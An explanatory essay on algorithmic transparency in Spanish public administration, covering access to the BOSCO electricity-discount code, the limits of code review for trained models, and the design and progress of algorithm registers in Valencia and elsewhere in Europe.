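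Civio made a related argument in court, saying that BOSCO translates the rules into computer language and so becomes the regulation that each applicant actually faces. The state's lawyers replied that the requirements are in the electricity law and a royal decree, where anyone can read them. They were right about the source of the rules, but the decree did not help the widows as long as suppliers followed BOSCO's result. Boix's demand for publication is persuasive for a program that applies general rules to everyone.

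The argument for publishing source code is less convincing for a tool that selects taxpayers for inspection, because revealing all its criteria could show people how to avoid being inspected. Graded access suits that case better. An independent expert could examine the whole program under a duty of confidentiality, while the public received a description and the results of the examination. Law 19/2013 provides for partial access, in which the authority removes protected passages, but it has no developed system for showing the complete code to selected people, so Cotino's proposal would require new legislation.

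With confidential access, Civio could read BOSCO's code but not publish it, so it might report an error to the ministry without being able to show the evidence to the people affected. The law would have to let recipients disclose unlawful behaviour and take it to court, or the authority could use confidentiality to contain criticism. Requiring confidentiality would be hard to defend for BOSCO, because the Supreme Court has weighed the security risk and still recognised access to the code.

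### What a reader can find in the code

Source code is most useful when a program carries out rules that people have written. In a simplified version of the electricity discount, a household qualifies if it has a low income, is a large family or lives on a minimum pension. If the programmer forgets the pension condition, a reader who compares the code with the decree will notice.

Someone who can only test the program has to try the right household. Three yes-or-no conditions produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the program gives the wrong answer for only one of them:

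| Low income | Large family | Minimum pension | Under the rule | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Granted | Refused |
| Each of the other seven combinations | | | Correct result | Correct result |

Testing all eight is easy, but the real rules involve income thresholds, household sizes and special circumstances, so a tester without the code may miss the combination that matters.

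The code still doesn't show everything that affects an applicant, such as an outdated income held by the tax office or the wrong number of children entered by a supplier. The version also matters, because a later one might no longer contain the error behind an old refusal. Civio asked in 2018 for the code in use at the time. Gabriele Vestri, in his chapter of the 2022 book, treats source code as one element of a system's functional model. In BOSCO's case, an investigator would also want the records of real decisions and the chance to run test cases.

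The code reveals much less when a model has learned from data. In *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*, Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the BOSCO judgment, distinguishes systems that follow predefined rules from those that learn from data. He notes that in deep learning it is hard to understand how each piece of data affects a prediction. The code of such a model may contain only general instructions for training a network and calculating its output. It would not show a penalty like the one that the network in the benefit example imposed on families from a certain district.

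Someone investigating a trained model therefore needs its test results, its parameters (the numbers set during training) and information about its training data. She also needs to run the model herself, since only changing inputs in combination exposed the district penalty. This makes Cotino's proposal to let outsiders use public systems particularly valuable for models whose code explains little.

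Testing and reading the code can both miss a bad choice of method. Gutiérrez David's chapter examines design errors in the Italian teacher program and in the model that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used in 2020 after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual adjusted teachers' proposed grades, partly using each school's past results. A strong pupil at a school with weak results could lose marks even if the software worked exactly as designed. Gutiérrez David therefore stresses validating such models, with examiners testing whether the method gives sound results before an authority applies it to people.

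The Supreme Court justified access to BOSCO's code as a way to check whether the program follows the rules it has to apply, which for the electricity discount are set out in a decree. When an authority uses a trained model to predict fraud or danger, there may be no comparable text that prescribes the result for each person. Someone requesting access would then have to ask for error rates and how they differ between groups, and a court would have to decide how much error the law allows.

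## Publishing a register of the algorithms an administration uses

Civio could ask for BOSCO's code because it knew that BOSCO existed. An applicant who has never heard of a program cannot request its documents or contest its result. Cotino puts the existence of a system first among the things an administration should disclose, and he wants administrations to publish it proactively, without waiting for a request. They usually do this through an algorithm register, a public list that describes each automated system an administration uses.

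*La transparencia algorítmica* (Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico, 2025) describes Helsinki and Amsterdam as pioneers. Both cities acted voluntarily. In *Gobierno abierto y calidad democrática* (Revista Valenciana d'Estudis Autonòmics, 2023), Cotino discussed the Valencian alternative, a legal duty, which he hoped would improve on such experiments. A city that publishes voluntarily can leave out an embarrassing program, and residents have no rule to invoke against the omission. Still, Cotino thought Barcelona, which had no such duty, was perhaps the best example in Spain.

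### What the Valencian law requires

Article 16.1.l of the Generalitat Valenciana's *Ley 1/2022, de 13 de abril, de la Generalitat, de Transparencia* (2022) requires the regional government and its agencies to list the algorithmic or AI systems that affect administrative procedures or public services. Each entry must clearly describe the system's design and operation and give its level of risk and a contact point.

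*La implantación de la transparencia algorítmica* describes this duty as the first strict legal obligation of its kind in Spain. Cotino coordinated the report, which the regional presidency paid for, and wrote the part on which systems the law covers. His co-authors were Boix Palop, Castellanos Claramunt, Adrián Palma Ortigosa and Alba Soriano Arnanz. The duty does not extend to town councils, so the council that scored families for rent support would not have to list its program.

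Cotino praises the scope of the law, which includes simple formulas as well as AI and applies whether or not an official makes the final decision. It also covers public services outside any formal procedure, such as chatbots, biometric identification and transport planning.

José Salvador Tárrega, the region's director general of transparency and the official in charge of the register, described a narrower duty in Aquí Medios de Comunicación's *Entrevista> José Tárrega / Director General de Transparencia* (2023). He spoke of AI systems connected with decisions made without human control. Under that reading, a department could keep a program off the register by having someone sign each result. Cotino's interpretation is closer to the text, which makes impact the condition for inclusion and does not mention human control.

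Cotino Hueso criticises the law as very sparing about what the entries must contain, and far behind the best British, French and Dutch practice. A department could write two sentences and claim to have given a "comprehensible description".

### Which systems to list first

The law does not define "impact" either. Cotino would consider whether a system produces legal or similarly serious effects, makes decisions about particular people, harms protected groups or shapes general policy. As in his earlier work, he also considers scale and automation.

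Cotino Hueso starts with the uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. He cites an estimate that these make up a third of public AI systems, but only 10% of public and private systems combined. He places his earlier ranking of public uses below them. To that ranking he adds two categories, data analysis for policymaking and the management of staff and purchasing, just above programs that answer the public's questions.

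The report sorts systems into three risk levels. High-risk systems go into the register with full information, medium-risk systems go in with less, and low-risk systems stay out. The middle level is hard to reconcile with Article 16.1.l, which requires the same items for every system that has an impact. A medium-risk entry could be shorter, but it could not lawfully omit the description, the risk or the contact.

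One of the report's scales puts programs that only apply fixed rules in its lowest category, as merely instrumental, along with word processors and translation software. BOSCO was supposed to be such a program, yet according to Civio it wrongly refused widows. If officials assumed that a program like this was correct, they could rate it low-risk and leave it out of the register, and nobody outside the administration would know to check it. The number of households BOSCO affects should put it in a higher category, but the report would be safer if it stopped presuming that rule-based programs are low-risk.

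### What an entry should contain

Cotino draws the register's contents from his longer article *Qué concreta transparencia e información de algoritmos e inteligencia artificial es la debida* (2023) and from foreign standards. He follows British practice in requiring authorities to state what a tool is not meant for, which alternatives they considered and how often they use it. Dutch guidelines add which organisations supply the data and how good the data are. He also wants the register to cover the training data, the system's logic, its influence on the decision, and the safeguards.

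Boix Palop and colleagues propose presenting this information in two layers. They accept restrictions that protect cybersecurity or intellectual property, or that prevent people from manipulating the system, provided the authority justifies each one thoroughly.

Take an invented example. A regional employment department gives grants to small firms that hire young people, and uses a model trained on past applications to pick out those that may contain false information. An official examines each flagged application. The system helps to detect fraud and to award subsidies, so it would count as high-risk. Its entry might look like this:

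| Field | Public | Restricted, with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find applications with false hiring data; not to judge which firms deserve a grant | Nothing |
| Alternatives | The department tried random checks, which found fewer false claims | Nothing |
| Role in the decision | Flags 1,000 of 20,000 applications a year; an official decides | Nothing |
| Logic | Compares declared hires with social security records and looks for patterns from past fraud | Exact weights and threshold, which would help firms to evade checks |
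| Data | Application forms, tax and social security records; training data from 2019 to 2024 | Individual files, to protect personal data |
| Model | Decision trees, version 2, in use since March 2026; name of supplier | Code that connects to the tax database, for security |
| Test results | 250 of the 1,000 flagged applications contained false data; results by size and age of firm | Nothing |
| Risk and safeguards | High; the model flags new firms more often; yearly audit; summary of the impact assessment | Passages of the full assessment that describe security weaknesses |
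| Supervision | Two trained officials, who can overrule the model | Nothing |
| Contact | The responsible unit, the data protection officer and the way to appeal | Nothing |

A reader of the register can work out that 750 of the 1,000 flagged applications contained no false data. This is useful to a firm whose grant is late because of a flag, and to an official tempted to treat a flag as proof. The firm still needs an individual explanation to learn why the model flagged its application, but it now knows from the register that a model was involved and whom to ask.

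### Finding the systems

An administration may not know which algorithms it uses. Palma and Castellanos, who wrote the report's section on governance, propose an office to search for these systems and a council to assess their risk. They develop the plan in a chapter of *Algoritmos abiertos y que no discriminen en el sector público* (2023), a volume that Cotino and Castellanos coordinated. The council would include outside experts, universities, civil society groups and technology companies. Cotino wants the office to answer to the regional president or the mayor, because it will have to chase departments for information and may need a superior to press them.

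He suggests that the office begin with existing records. Royal Decree 203/2021 requires a public body's official website for electronic procedures to carry an up-to-date list of its automated actions. The list must describe their design and operation, the means of accountability and the data used to configure and train them. In central government, the competent authority must also authorise each automated action in a published resolution that states how to appeal. Cotino considers the decree a timid advance. The required list would not include the grant model, because an official takes the final decision.

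The inventories of data processing that the GDPR requires could fill that gap. They show what an organisation does with personal data, and any impact assessments point to the riskier uses. But a program that handles no personal data would not appear in these inventories.

Purchasing offers a third opportunity to collect this information. In December 2022 Barcelona published a protocol with a common method for buying algorithmic systems and admitting pilot projects. Linking such checks to the register would let an office collect the information before the city signs a contract, when a supplier has most reason to cooperate. But Barcelona applies the protocol systematically only to high-risk systems, so it avoids assessing the impact of every system but leaves out simpler programs. A purchasing check also misses software that a department writes itself. For new systems, the Valencian report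 therefore relies on an existing regional decree that requires an authority to approve computer applications before use.

### The Valencian register and its neighbours

Valencia has a register called GVA ConfIA. The plan in Open Government Partnership's *Create a Public Algorithmic Registry* scheduled a prototype for March 2025 and the first public entries for May, three years after the law. The plan included systems without AI, as Cotino had wanted, and gave Civio a part in designing the pilot.

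By the end of 2025 the register had grown from two systems to 18, in areas such as health, education, employment and social services, according to the government's own review, Generalitat Valenciana's *Informe de evaluación del cumplimiento de las líneas de acción estratégicas* (2026). The review also reports that the underlying inventory grew from 61 to 84 fields. Generalitat Valenciana's *Decret 54/2025, de 15 d’abril, del Consell, de simplificació administrativa* (2025) now also includes the duty to register algorithms.

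The review rates this line of work as 100% complete, a score that measures planned tasks. It does not estimate how many systems the government uses, so eighteen could be most of them or a small fraction. The number of fields also does not show how many the departments have filled in or how many the public can see.

Catalonia has followed with a general register, which Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico described in 2025 as still in development. At that time, a separate register of 170 health tools gave the public only aggregate information. According to AOC's *The Government promotes the transparència of algorithms with a new public registry*, the Catalan government has since put the general register online, and it includes rule-based algorithms with a significant impact. Barcelona announced a municipal register in 2021 but did not have it running four years later, despite having a procurement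 protocol.

In March 2025, Spain had no national register of algorithms, and IA Ciudadana, a coalition of civil society groups, called for a compulsory one. According to *Un registro de algoritmos, el primer paso para una IA transparente*, which Civio published before La Marea, the coalition wants the register to cover every algorithm that makes decisions with a public impact, including those already in use and those used in policing and at borders. The EU's database of high-risk systems would leave out BOSCO and keep police and migration systems in a closed section. Under Spanish Law 15/2022 on equal treatment, public bodies are to favour transparency and reduce bias in algorithms, but only where technically feasible. Cotino acknowledges in his part of the Valencian report that these provisions are not prescriptive.

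### Does compulsion work?

La Marea counts 34 active registers in Europe and reports that the voluntary ones list the fewest algorithms, which supports Cotino's preference for a legal duty. Individual registers do not always fit this pattern. The Dutch register had more than 600 entries, although the parliamentary motion calling for a register had not become law, while the Valencian register, which is required by statute, had 18. A national administration runs far more programs than a regional one, so these totals alone cannot show what effect the legal duty had.

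The United Kingdom has required all central government departments to use its recording standard since 2024. France went further in 2016 by requiring public bodies to publish the rules of the main algorithms behind individual decisions. Comparing registers fairly would require knowing what share of the systems in use each one includes, which an administration can calculate only after a thorough search for those systems. Valencia's three-year delay shows that a duty achieves little until someone has the staff and authority to carry it out.

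### Cost, old entries and vague descriptions

Cotino admits that setting up a register is far from simple. He proposes starting with the systems that have the greatest impact and reusing existing records. Diari València's *Generalitat promotes responsible AI use to improve public services* (2026) reports that the Valencian government has offered its ConfIA software to other administrations to reduce their costs. Sharing software saves on programming, but each department still has to describe its own systems, and small town councils may have nobody able to do it.

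Keeping entries current may take more work than writing them. If all 84 inventory fields applied to all 18 Valencian systems, officials would have 1,512 items to maintain (18 × 84). Cotino's article calls for continuous updating. The approval procedure should catch new programs but may miss a changed threshold or a retrained model, so every entry needs a version number and a date. IA Ciudadana also wants registers to keep entries for systems that an administration has withdrawn, which would help anyone contesting an old refusal.

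Vague descriptions are the hardest problem for Cotino because, as he found, Article 16.1.l does not list the fields he wants in each register entry. He rejects generic statements of purpose, and an entry with all those fields would be hard to fill with empty phrases, but he left the choice of fields to the proposed council. A resident who finds a two-sentence entry would therefore have to argue that it is not "comprehensible".

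Even a poor entry names a system and a contact, which is enough to start a request for access. Under the Valencian plan, if people repeatedly request the same information, the government will consider adding a field for it to every entry.
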